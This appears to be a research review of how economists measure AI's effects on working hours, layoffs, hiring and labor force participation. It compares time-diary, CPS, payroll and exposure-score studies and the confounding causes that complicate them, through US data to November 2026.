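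Diaries avoid these errors because respondents don't have to imagine a week without AI. If an analyst wrongly believes AI saved her an afternoon, her diary won't show a free afternoon. But a diary can't show why an afternoon was free unless it includes a question about AI.

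## What do the data show so far for workers exposed to AI?

Time diaries contain no question about AI, so economists use them to compare occupations with more and less AI exposure. The largest such study found that workers in more exposed occupations spent more time on paid work, the reverse of what one would expect if AI were replacing it.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses ATUS diaries from 2004 to 2023, covering 124,385 people aged 16 to 65. People in more exposed occupations worked longer and had less leisure, and the gap widened in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

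### How much longer exposed workers worked

For the comparison around ChatGPT's release, Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by how much generative AI could improve the way people do their tasks. The scores behind the ranking came from another team, which had a language model judge each task. Using only the diaries for 2022 and 2023, they estimated an equation of this form:

weekly hours = β × exposure rank × (1 in 2023, 0 in 2022) + personal characteristics + occupation, state, industry and calendar effects + error

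The occupation effects remove lasting differences between jobs, such as managers working longer than cashiers. The state and industry effects remove anything that changed hours across a whole state or industry in one of the years. The remaining term, β, measures the additional rise in hours in 2023 for each step up the ranking. It came to 0.075, so the difference between an occupation at the 25th percentile and one at the 75th is 0.075 × 50 = 3.75 hours of extra work a week. That is more than a tenth of the sample's average of 35.2 hours a week, counting days off. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours.

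To study the full twenty years, the researchers used patents to build a measure of AI exposure that changes over time. They took the most-cited 1 percent of AI patents each year, about 9,000 in all, and had a GPT model rate how closely each one matched the tasks of each of about 950 occupations. An occupation's exposure in a given year is the sum of its ratings over the previous five years. Management analysts are among the most exposed, and barbers and meat packers are among the least.

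| Comparison | Exposure measure | Extra work per week, 75th percentile against 25th |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 with 2022 | Usefulness of generative AI for the tasks | 3.75 hours |
| 2004–2023, between occupations | AI patents | 2.25 hours |
| 2004–2023, within the same occupation | AI patents | 1.15 hours |

Summaries of the study often quote 3.15 or 2.2 hours. The figures in the table come from the draft of December 2025.

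The 2.25-hour figure is the weakest evidence about AI, since it comes partly from differences between jobs that have nothing to do with AI. Management analysts probably worked longer than barbers before anyone used AI at work. The patents also include handwriting recognition from 2000 and word completion from 2002, so the measure captures the spread of computers as well as AI. The 1.15-hour estimate avoids the first problem because it follows the same occupation over time, but it describes a climb of 50 places in the ranking, which few occupations can have made.

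### Why AI might lengthen the working day

Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours with a standard model of a firm that can't observe its worker's effort directly. The worker's output is p × e plus random noise, where e is effort (here, hours) and p is how much each unit of effort produces. The firm pays a fixed sum plus a share s of the output. In the textbook version of the model, the firm's best choice of s and the worker's response are:

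s = p² ÷ (p² + r × c × v)

e = s × p ÷ c

Here r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, and v is the variance of the noise. If r, c, v and p all equal 1, the worker gets half of any extra output and effort is 0.5. If AI raises p by 20 percent, the share rises to 0.59 and effort to 0.71. If AI instead helps the firm monitor its staff and halves v, effort rises to 0.67. In both cases the firm gains by rewarding effort more, and the worker responds with longer hours. If AI does the worker's job instead of helping with it, p falls, so the firm rewards effort less and the worker's hours fall.

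This version of the model leaves out people's tendency to take more time off as they earn more. Jiang and colleagues therefore expect hours to rise most where workers keep little of the gain. They find larger increases where a few employers dominate local hiring and where strong competition between firms passes the gains on to customers.

Their other tests mostly fit the model too. Longer hours are more strongly associated with patents that would help with a job's tasks than with patents in general, with a difference of 2.8 hours a week between the quartiles. After the move to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in occupations where AI could monitor staff. Employment didn't fall in exposed occupations, as it should have if the remaining workers were covering for colleagues who had lost their jobs.

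The evidence on wages is less convincing. Hourly pay is 0.34 percent higher for each percentile in the ranking of occupations that AI helps, or about 17 percent higher at the third quartile than at the first. That gap is too large for AI to have caused by 2023, so at least part of it probably exists because AI helps with jobs that already paid well.

### Is the increase too large?

A rise of 3.75 hours a week in one year is hard to believe as an effect of AI. If hours had stayed the same in the least exposed occupations and risen with exposure as estimated, the average worker would have worked nearly four hours more a week in 2023 than in 2022, and neither the CPS nor the CES recorded anything like that. Hours may instead have fallen in the less exposed occupations, which would produce the same β, or much of the difference may be due to chance.

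Few people were using AI at work in 2023. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that only about 30 percent of American workers did so even in early 2025. They also estimate that use would be about 34 percentage points higher in an occupation with the highest possible exposure score than in one with a score of zero. The gap in use between the quartiles must be smaller than that, and in 2023 it was probably smaller still. But even with a 34-point gap, each user would have had to work 11 more hours a week to produce a difference of 3.75 hours. AI could also have affected people who didn't use it, for example if bosses began to expect more from everyone, but hardly by enough to explain the rest of the difference.

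Chance could easily have inflated the estimate, because a statistically significant result from a survey this small is likely to be too high. If the two years contain about 10,000 usable diaries and the design effect is 1.6, as in the earlier calculations for the ATUS, the smallest difference between the quartiles that the comparison would usually detect is about 3 hours a week. If the true effect were one hour, most samples would show nothing significant, and the few significant estimates would be at least 2 hours.

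The comparison also covers only one year before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether hours in exposed occupations were already rising relative to others. Jiang and colleagues found a larger effect in states where more people searched for ChatGPT on Google in December 2022, as one would expect if the chatbot were responsible. But these states may differ in other ways, such as having more office workers.

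Finally, the sample leaves out the technology sector, including information companies and scientific and technical services, because Jiang and colleagues wanted to study industries that use AI rather than invent it. This excludes many of the programmers whose work AI may be replacing fastest. The diaries for 2024 and 2025 are now public, so researchers could repeat the comparison for years when many more people used AI. For now, the study is a good reason not to assume that AI shortens the working day, but its largest estimate is probably too high.

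### Shorter hours in the monthly survey

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) found that hours fell in occupations that became more exposed to AI. It used CPS data to compare October 2022 through March 2023 with the same six months two years later.

Dominski and Lee measured how exposure changed as AI improved. They defined five stages of AI, from machine learning before ChatGPT to agents that complete whole tasks with little supervision, and asked language models what percentage of each task AI could do at each stage. A customer service representative's exposure was about 50 percent with the first chatbots and above 80 percent with models that could reason. They then tested whether labor market outcomes had worsened more in occupations whose exposure had risen more.

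Where exposure to AI rose more, employment fell, unemployment rose, and people worked fewer hours in their main job. Dominski and Lee found the largest effects among men and among workers under 30 or over 50. College graduates lost fewer jobs than other workers but saw larger changes in their hours and the structure of their work. One would expect this if employers adjust the hours of experienced staff before dismissing them.

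Dominski and Lee argue that hours may react sooner than jobs because firms keep their staff while they are still unsure what AI can do. When they split the two years, they found that unemployment rose in the first and employment fell in the second. But they describe the fall in hours only over the two years together, so their results don't show whether hours began to fall before unemployment rose.

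It is also uncertain whether unemployment or employment changes first. The CPS assigns unemployed people to their last occupation. An illustrator who loses her job counts as an unemployed illustrator until she finds work in a shop, and then as an employed shop assistant. Unemployment among illustrators can therefore rise and fall while the number of employed illustrators stays low. The survey also can't assign an occupation to a graduate who has never had a job, so unemployment by occupation misses some of the people most likely to be affected.

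Occupation figures in the CPS are also very noisy. The survey reaches roughly 45,000 workers a month across about 500 detailed occupations, an average of some 90 per occupation. Allowing for repeat interviews, six months of data cover about 200 different people in each. On the earlier assumptions, average hours in a single occupation would have to change by about four hours a week for the survey to detect it reliably. Dominski and Lee reasonably dropped the smallest occupations and looked for a pattern across the rest, but they acknowledge that the public data don't allow proper standard errors.

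Both findings about hours could be right, because the two studies measure different things. Jiang and colleagues' data end in 2023, when chatbots were new and mostly helped people with their own tasks. Dominski and Lee's later period runs to March 2025, when AI could do more of the work itself. Jiang and colleagues also counted the hours of people without jobs, left out technology companies, and used diaries instead of answers about the previous week. Neither result is strong enough to settle whether AI has lengthened or shortened the working week so far.

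In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided the problem of small samples by linking a large survey of workers to administrative records of hours and pay. They could also identify who used chatbots. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied. However, recorded hours probably miss the same changes in salaried work that the CES misses.

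### Layoffs, postings and people leaving work

Hartley and colleagues looked for job losses in the CPS and in online job postings that the company Lightcast collects. In the CPS, they linked the same people from month to month to see who had moved from a job into unemployment or out of the labor force. They grouped workers into about 85 broad occupations and compared the period after ChatGPT's release with the nearly two years before it.

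Each effect is for a difference of ten percentage points in predicted AI use, which is the use expected in an occupation given its exposure. Predicted use avoids a bias that actual use could introduce. Firms in trouble may push their staff to use AI, and actual use would then be correlated with job losses that AI had not caused.

| Outcome, per ten points of predicted AI use | Estimate | Standard error |
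|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% | 2.7 |
| Workers becoming unemployed each month | +0.14 percentage points | 0.12 |
| Workers leaving the labor force each month | +0.03 percentage points | 0.07 |

None of the estimates is statistically different from zero. Hartley and colleagues conclude that nothing close to large-scale displacement had happened by late 2025, when their CPS data end.

That conclusion is fair, but the estimates are also consistent with considerable harm. In a normal month, about 11 in every 1,000 workers move from a job into unemployment. The central estimate is that this rises by 1.4 per 1,000 for each ten points of AI use, an increase of about an eighth. The data can't rule out a rise of up to 3.7 per 1,000, which would be a third more job losses. An official looking for an early warning would want to know about changes of that size, but this method can't distinguish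 them from zero.

The estimates for participation are more precise. For every ten points of predicted AI use, the best estimate is that an extra 0.3 workers per 1,000 left the labor force each month, and the figure is at most about 2. Robots and dial telephones changed participation while unemployment stayed low, but participation shows no clear effect from AI so far. The test would miss anyone who never got a first job, since it only follows people who were employed the month before.

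As a check, Hartley and colleagues replaced their exposure score with one from *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic. Postings then fell by 11 percent for every ten points of predicted use, and the result was highly significant. Hartley and colleagues give it little weight because the Anthropic score draws on what people actually do with AI, and they avoid data on actual use for the same reason they discount this score. Their caution is reasonable, but a score based on real use could also be better at identifying the occupations where AI has started to replace work. The estimated fall is 3 percent with their score and 11 percent with Anthropic's, so the result depends heavily on which score is used.

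Hartley and colleagues report that two other studies from 2026 agree with them. Researchers at the California Policy Lab looked for AI-related job losses in the state's unemployment insurance claims. California is a good place to look because it has so many technology companies. Economists at the New York Fed used job postings to look for early effects of AI.

The same team surveyed 25,146 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, and found that fear of AI far exceeds any measured effect. The average worker put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent. People who used AI at work put it at 25 percent, and their estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher for every ten extra hours of use a week. Workers who feared for their jobs were more likely to use AI for programming and mathematics, while people who used it for writing were less worried.

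The users may have learned from experience how much of their job AI can do, in which case their fears would be an earlier signal than any official series. They may also have misjudged how employers will use it. Hartley and colleagues don't claim to know which is true, and it is too early to tell. Expectations would be cheap to track, but they have never been tested against actual job losses, so they are a poor basis for policy.

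### Where hiring fell first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the clearest effect so far, a 19 percent shortfall in employment among young workers in highly exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory found weak evidence in the CPS that firms had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Hartley and colleagues also cite research on résumés and job postings that shows fewer jobs for junior staff.

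These results are compatible with AI having no effect on layoffs. Suppose that 8 of every 100 workers in an exposed occupation are aged 22 to 25. A shortfall of 19 percent among them is about 1.5 workers, so the occupation shrinks by about 1.5 percent. If firms made this reduction by not replacing people who left, nobody moved from a job into unemployment, and a study of layoffs would find no effect.

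Total postings could also easily hide the change, because an employer who switches from advertising for graduates to advertising for people with five years' experience still posts the same number of vacancies. The Lightcast data that Hartley and colleagues used also end in February 2025, sixteen months before the payroll records do.

The slower job finding that Kaymak reports in exposed occupations fits too, because Hartley and colleagues measured only how often people lost or left jobs. The main studies compare as follows:

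| Study | Data | What changed in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | US diaries to 2023 | Hours rose, employment didn't change |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024, linked to payroll records | No significant change in hours or pay |
| Dominski and Lee | CPS to March 2025 | Unemployment rose first, then employment fell; hours fell over the two years |
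| Hartley and colleagues | Postings to February 2025, CPS to November 2025 | No significant change in postings, layoffs or labor force exit |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | CPS since late 2022 | Hiring of young people slowed, on weak evidence |
| Kaymak | US unemployment since late 2022 | Job searches took longer and unemployment rose |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell behind |

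Hiring appears to have changed first, and unemployment in exposed occupations rose soon after or at about the same time. No study here shows a change in participation. The two studies that found a change in hours found opposite directions, and neither can show that hours changed before hiring did. Hours have therefore been a poor early warning so far, but the data record salaried work badly and cover only the first few years of a technology that has kept improving.

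Most of these studies also end before AI agents that can do a day's work became common in 2026. Only the payroll study covers any of 2026. Dominski and Lee planned a public dashboard that would update their results with each month's CPS, which would greatly shorten the delay.

### The American totals in November 2026

If AI were replacing labor on a large scale, national figures should show it by now. They mostly show a labor market with very little growth in the number of people available to work:

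| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Average private-sector workweek | 34.3 hours | 34.4 hours |
| Participation rate, as published | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Participation rate, with the 2026 population weights | About 62.1% | 61.8% |

Most of the figures come from J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). The earlier workweek and participation rate come from the National Association of Manufacturers' *Labor Participation Edges Higher as Employment Ratios Slip*. The adjusted participation rate subtracts the 0.4 points that the new weights removed.

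The unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point in a year, well beyond what chance would explain. The adjusted participation rate fell by about 0.3 points, slightly less than the 0.36 needed for statistical significance over a year. People leaving the labor force may therefore explain part of the fall in unemployment, but the share of adults with jobs has not dropped. It was about 59.3 percent in November 2026, compared with 59.1 percent in December 2025 on the same weights. For people aged 25 to 54, Berger puts the employment-population ratio at 80.7 percent, unchanged from October. The ratio for this age group is the strongest evidence against widespread displacement, but it leaves out most of the young workers whose employment has fallen behind.

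November's loss of 6,000 jobs followed an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Welcome to the new zero* that the job growth needed to keep unemployment steady may now be close to zero. Berger thinks the number is still somewhat above zero and attributes the rest of November's odd result to noise.

The industries that lost jobs don't seem to be the ones AI would affect first. Rainey lists losses of 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality and 13,000 in transportation and warehousing, while manufacturing gained 13,000 with help from investment in AI. Building the chips and data centers for AI takes workers, so AI can raise employment in one industry while it slows hiring in another. But all of these changes are small, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts none of them as clear.

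Some employers could be shortening workers' weeks without changing the average much. If that were common, more people should be working part time because they can't get full-time hours. Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) reports that the number of these workers fell 8 percent in a month. Part of that drop probably only reversed an increase in October, which Berger noted.

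Unemployment duration looks more worrying. The median unemployed person had been searching for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years, and 28 percent had been searching for at least 27 weeks. Kaymak found slower job finding in exposed occupations, so AI could be a cause. But Berger argues that the median is misleading, because the number of people unemployed for less than 15 weeks has fallen while the number searching longer has stayed the same.

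About 1.9 million people, or 28 percent of the 6.9 million unemployed, had been searching for work for 27 weeks or more. The same number a year earlier would have been only 25 percent of the 7.8 million then unemployed, so the share can rise by three points without any increase in the number of long-term unemployed. It is still a little odd that long-term unemployment didn't fall in a year when the labor market improved. That could mean some people's skills are no longer in demand, but the totals don't show whether those people came from occupations exposed to AI.

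Weaker demand for labor might also appear in pay. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 percent over the year, while prices rose by about 3.7 percent, so real pay fell slightly. Higher inflation would have lowered real pay with or without AI.

Productivity has grown quickly. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, while manufacturing productivity grew at only 0.3 percent. Quarterly rates vary a lot, so the change over a whole year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts that change at 2.1 percent.

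AI may explain some of this growth, but probably not most of it. The share of working hours that workers say AI saves them has been rising by about half a percentage point a year. Even if workers had turned all of that added time into output, it would explain about a quarter of the year's productivity growth, and the surveys suggest that they spend some of the time they save on breaks.

If business output grew at about the same annual rate as GDP in the third quarter, 4.2 percent, hours worked rose at an annual rate of roughly 0.6 percent. That doesn't look like the pattern Galí found after earlier improvements in technology, when output grew while hours fell.

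## How can an AI effect be told apart from other causes?

American workers estimated that AI was saving them about 51 minutes a week in mid-2026. Even if all of that time came off the working week, average hours would fall by only about 2 percent. Several other causes can change hours or participation by as much, so economists have to account for them before attributing a change to AI.

### What else moves hours and participation

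| Cause | Hours per worker | Participation rate | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession or higher interest rates | Fall | Falls slowly | Factory hours move by a few percent; US unemployment rose by 5 points in 2007–09 |
| Ageing | Fall slightly | Falls | 0.3 points of participation for each half-point rise in the share of adults over 65 |
| Lower immigration | Little change | Falls slightly | 0.05 points for every million fewer adults |
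| More young people in school | Little change | Falls | 0.14 points if another 1 percent of 16-to-24-year-olds study instead of working |
| Remote work | Unclear | Probably rises | Unknown |
| Better games and other leisure technology | Fall among young men | Falls among young men | 1.5 to 3 percent of young men's hours since 2004 |

The effect sizes for ageing, immigration and school are this report's own estimates. They assume a labor force participation rate of 75 percent for both adults under 65 and arriving immigrants, and 20 percent for older adults. They also assume that one adult in seven is aged 16 to 24.

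Ageing alone could explain most of the recent fall in American participation, which was about 0.3 percentage points in the year to November 2026 after adjusting for the new population weights. Comparing participation within narrow age bands removes most of this effect. School enrolment is harder to adjust for, because a graduate who can't find a first job may stay at university. Higher enrolment can therefore be either an alternative explanation for lower participation or a result of AI.

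### Weak job growth with falling unemployment

American unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026, although employers added few jobs. Ageing and lower immigration can produce this combination without any help from AI, because they reduce the number of new jobs the country needs. Economists call the number that keeps unemployment steady break-even job growth:

break-even jobs per month = monthly growth in the labor force × (1 − unemployment rate)

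If the adult population grows by 200,000 a month and participation stays at 61.9 percent, the labor force grows by about 124,000. Employers then need to add 119,000 jobs a month to keep unemployment at 4.1 percent. If lower immigration cuts population growth to 50,000 a month and retirements lower participation by 0.02 points a month, population growth adds 31,000 people to the labor force and retirements remove 55,000. Employers could then cut 23,000 jobs a month without raising the unemployment rate.

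The United States has moved in this direction. The San Francisco Fed's *Immigration and Changes in Labor Force Demographics* (2025) put net migration at 2.2 million in 2024 and about half a million in 2025. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, projects in *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade* that the US-born population aged 20 to 64 will fall every year for ten years. The Dallas Fed estimates that break-even growth fell from about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 to 10,000 in July 2025, and to slightly below zero on average from August to December.

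When break-even employment growth is near zero, a month of job losses means much less than it used to. Murray and Vidangos calculate in *Labor Force Growth, Breakeven Employment, and Potential GDP Growth* (2026) that employment would then be almost as likely to fall as to rise in any month. Axios reports in *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) that the two Federal Reserve economists would not find a monthly loss of 100,000 jobs unusual in 2026.

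The figures for the year to November 2026 fit this account. Berger's adjusted labor force grew by 337,000, or 28,000 a month, so about 27,000 new jobs a month would have kept unemployment steady. Employers had been adding an average of 67,000 a month. At the 2023 break-even rate, the same job growth would have raised unemployment by more than a percentage point over the year.

A smaller labor force doesn't rule out AI, since people who give up on work because of AI also shrink it. But there is little sign of that among 25-to-54-year-olds. The share of them with jobs in March 2026 was the same as its 2024 average, according to Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey*, and it was no lower in November. A shortage of workers should push up pay, but real pay fell, so employers' demand for labor was probably weak too.

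Nobody knows precisely how much immigration has fallen. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) estimates that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the United States than arrived in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that 408,000 more arrived than left (cited in Kolko, *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates*). If 60 percent of migrants join the labor force, the gap between the highest and lowest of these estimates amounts to about 35,000 jobs a month. That is more than the break-even rate for the year to November 2026, so an AI effect of a few tens of thousands of jobs a month could easily go unnoticed in the national totals.

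### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

Because national totals mix so many causes, economists usually compare occupations with each other:

1. They give every occupation a score for how much of its work AI could do or already does.
2. They sort workers into groups by the score of their occupation.
3. They choose a date, usually the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.
4. For each group, they subtract the average outcome before that date from the average after it.
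5. They subtract the change in the less exposed group from the change in the more exposed group.

The result is called a difference-in-differences estimate. Subtracting twice removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a holiday in the survey week, as well as lasting differences between the groups, which are large. *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study by the think tank EIG that splits occupations into five exposure groups, finds that the more exposed workers were already better paid and less often unemployed.

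For example, suppose that average weekly hours in the more exposed group fall from 40.0 in 2022 to 39.2 in 2025, and in the less exposed group from 36.0 to 35.8. The estimated effect of AI is −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6 hours, or 36 minutes a week. Whether we should believe it depends on what happened before 2022. Here are two possible histories:

| Weekly hours | 2019, with an earlier trend | 2019, before a hiring boom | 2022 | 2025 |
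|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 40.6 | 39.4 | 40.0 | 39.2 |
| Less exposed | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| Gap | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

An earlier trend would mean that the gap was already shrinking by 0.2 hours a year and kept shrinking at the same speed after ChatGPT. A hiring boom would mean that firms short of software staff had them work unusually long weeks in 2022, and that the gap was back to its 2019 level by 2025. In both cases the true effect of AI could be zero, but comparing only the 2022 and 2025 figures would give a loss of 36 minutes. The estimate would be much more believable if the gap had been steady at 4.0 hours for several years before 2022.

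Researchers therefore check whether the groups were moving apart or together before the date they chose. With noisy data, this check can miss a real trend. If each group is a quarter of all workers, comparing two single months of the CPS would usually detect a change in the gap only if it were about 47 minutes or more, so the check could miss even three years of the trend in the example. Comparing yearly averages would detect smaller changes.

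### Problems that began before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that workers in each of 22 broad occupations were claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Risk in the most exposed occupations then leveled off after the release, when one would expect AI to have raised it.

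Frank and colleagues think interest rates may explain much of the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT came out, and the gap followed its policy rate. If the analysis leaves out interest rates, exposed occupations appear to do clearly worse after ChatGPT. If it lets interest rates affect the two groups differently, the additional effect after ChatGPT is no longer statistically significant.

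However, interest rates rose in almost the same months that people started using chatbots, so a statistical model can easily attribute an effect of one to the other. The early start of the rise is better evidence against AI than the interest rate test. A period of falling rates would help separate the two causes, because the exposed occupations should then recover if borrowing costs were the main problem.

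Because unemployment insurance claims miss most graduates looking for a first job, Frank and colleagues also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This seriously challenges the view that young workers' problems began with that release. But the job histories end in December 2024, so they can't show what caused the shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues track in payroll records to June 2026.

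Remote work is another problem, because the office jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that AI can help with. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds that online job adverts in Britain fell by about 16 percent more in an occupation at the third quartile of AI exposure than in one at the first quartile. The difference was already changing before ChatGPT's release. The correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.82 across occupations, so one accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other (0.82² = 0.67). Only the remaining third can help researchers separate the effects of AI and remote work, and it isn't enough here.

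Jobs exposed to AI may also react differently to recessions. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) points out that exposure scores are high for cognitive and clerical work, which doesn't rise and fall with the economy the way other work does. In its data for nine broad occupation groups across countries, employment in more exposed groups grew less when a hiring index meant to measure AI activity was higher. Most of these estimates were not statistically significant, and over the whole period the more exposed groups grew faster.

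Dominski and Lee reduce these problems by following changes in what AI can do instead of relying on one release date. They also adjust for the age, education, sex, race and region of each occupation's workers, and check that occupations whose exposure later rose weren't already following a different trend. They still can't rule out remote work, the contraction of the technology sector or the end of the pandemic hiring boom in office jobs.

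### Kinds of exposure score

The choice of score can change the result as much as the choice of date, as it did for Hartley and colleagues' estimates of job postings. These are the main kinds of score:

| Score | Built from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical capability | Judgments of which tasks AI could do or speed up | People may not use AI for those tasks |
| Chat logs | Conversations with a chatbot, sorted by task | Covers one company's users and usually doesn't record their occupations |
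| Surveyed use | Workers' own answers about whether they use AI | Leaves out AI that replaces a worker instead of assisting her |
| BLS categories | Three theoretical scores and two based on chat logs | Ranks occupations against each other only |

A widely used theoretical score, by Eloundou and colleagues, is the share of an occupation's tasks in which a language model could at least double a worker's productivity. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, AI could help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90 percent in office and administrative ones, but that people use its model Claude for a smaller share of tasks.

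Chat logs record real use, but the number of chats about a task depends on three things:

chats about a task = amount of that work in the economy × share of workers using AI for it × chats needed each time

If ten times as many people write reports as draft contracts, and the same share of each group uses AI for the task, there will be ten times as many chats about reports. The score would then make report writers look far more exposed than contract drafters.

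Estimates of AI's effect on employment also depend on which company's chat logs researchers use to measure exposure to AI. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) repeatedly compares employment in 2022 with employment in 2023 and 2024, keeping the workers and method the same and changing only the platform behind the exposure score. The estimated effect differs between platforms because their users differ, so an exposure score based on chats partly measures who uses the chatbot.

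In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations into low, moderate, high and very high AI exposure. It combined five outside sources, three of them theoretical and two based on chats with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A single official list gives researchers less room to pick a score that produces the result they expect. But the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) warns that a category is not an estimate of worker replacement and does not separate jobs AI automates from jobs it assists. The theoretical sources also reflect what AI could do by mid-2023, before agents could finish long tasks alone.

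A high exposure score can't be read as a forecast of job losses. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations with very high exposure. Yet the Bureau's own projections show customer service losing 141,800 jobs by 2035, a fall of 5 percent, while web development grows by nearly 4 percent.

### Who actually uses AI

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026 to find out how well the scores match real use. They asked for each person's occupation, then listed its ten most important tasks, taken from the O*NET database. Workers marked the tasks they performed and the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

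In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but more than half used it in only 40 percent of occupations. Fewer than 3 percent of individual tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them.

The scores explain some of the differences between occupations, but far from all:

| Score | Share of the variation in AI use between occupations that it explains |
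|---|---|
| Abilities an occupation needs that AI has (Felten and colleagues, 2021) | 53% |
| Tasks AI could speed up, broadest version (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024) | 50% |
| Overlap with patents (Webb, 2020) | 23% |
| Tasks AI could speed up, narrowest version (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024) | 5% |
| Suitability for machine learning (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018) | 1% |

The scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. Even a person's exact occupation explains less than 18 percent of the variation, and the two best scores explain 8 or 9 percent. Some people use AI for many of their tasks, while others doing the same work hardly use it. Age, sex, race and education explain little of this difference, but experience with AI seems to matter. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more tasks than newer users in similar jobs.

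The largest prediction errors are in clerical work. The broadest Eloundou score predicted that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but 17 percent did. For receptionists, the prediction was 54 percent and the actual figure was 8 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills may limit these workers' use of AI.

That doesn't make clerical jobs safe. A receptionist whose employer installs an automated phone system doesn't use AI in her job, and once she is laid off, surveys of workers no longer include her. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of switchboard operators to fall by 26 percent by 2035, partly because of automated phone systems. Surveyed use is probably the best guide to where AI saves workers time, but a theoretical score may be better for finding jobs that AI could replace outright.

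Some occupations use AI more than predicted, and part of that difference may be chance. Bick and colleagues report that 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, against a prediction of 21 percent. They include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a sample of that size, a share of about half has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Bick and colleagues also compared each task's share of AI use in their survey with its share in chat logs. The correlation was only 0.11 for OpenAI's logs, 0.34 for Anthropic's and 0.10 for Microsoft's. One reason is that chats usually don't reveal the user's job. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats count as editing documents, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. A lawyer who edits a contract may end up in the same category as a professional editor. The rankings of tasks agree better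 than the shares do, so chat logs may still be good enough to sort occupations into a few broad groups.

### Why time diaries are weak here

In 2025 the ATUS collected only about seven diaries from working people for each of some 500 detailed occupations, and about half of those diaries cover a weekend day. Researchers therefore have to combine many occupations to get a usable average. Even then, a year-to-year comparison of the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed would usually miss a difference smaller than about 6 hours a week, while AI saves the average worker less than one hour a week.

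The diaries don't show who uses AI, so comparing occupations mixes users with non-users. If AI cut each user's work week by two hours and 17 percent of medical secretaries used it, the average medical secretary would work only about 20 minutes less a week.

Time-use diaries go back to 2003, so researchers can check whether workers more and less exposed to AI were already diverging long before ChatGPT, although they would have to pool several years of data to detect a trend of ordinary size.

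### If AI affects every job at once

Comparing occupations can show only how much more AI has affected some jobs than others. Anything it does to all of them equally drops out in the subtraction. Suppose there are two groups of the same size, and everyone who uses AI works two hours less a week:

| | Users in the more exposed group | Users in the less exposed group | True fall in average hours | Fall the comparison would show |
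|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early on | 65% | 25% | 0.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Later | 85% | 75% | 1.6 hours | 0.2 hours |

The true effect nearly doubles between the two dates, while the estimate shrinks by three-quarters. This could happen as AI spreads, since Bick and colleagues find that people who use it for one task tend to start using it for others. The method might then make AI's effect appear to fade while it was growing.

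Changes across the whole economy cause the same difficulty. If AI lowers prices, customers have more money to spend on everything, which creates work in exposed and less exposed jobs alike. Workers who can't get office jobs may compete for work in shops and restaurants, which may reduce hours there too. Acemoglu and Restrepo had this problem when studying robots, so their national estimate depends on an economic model.

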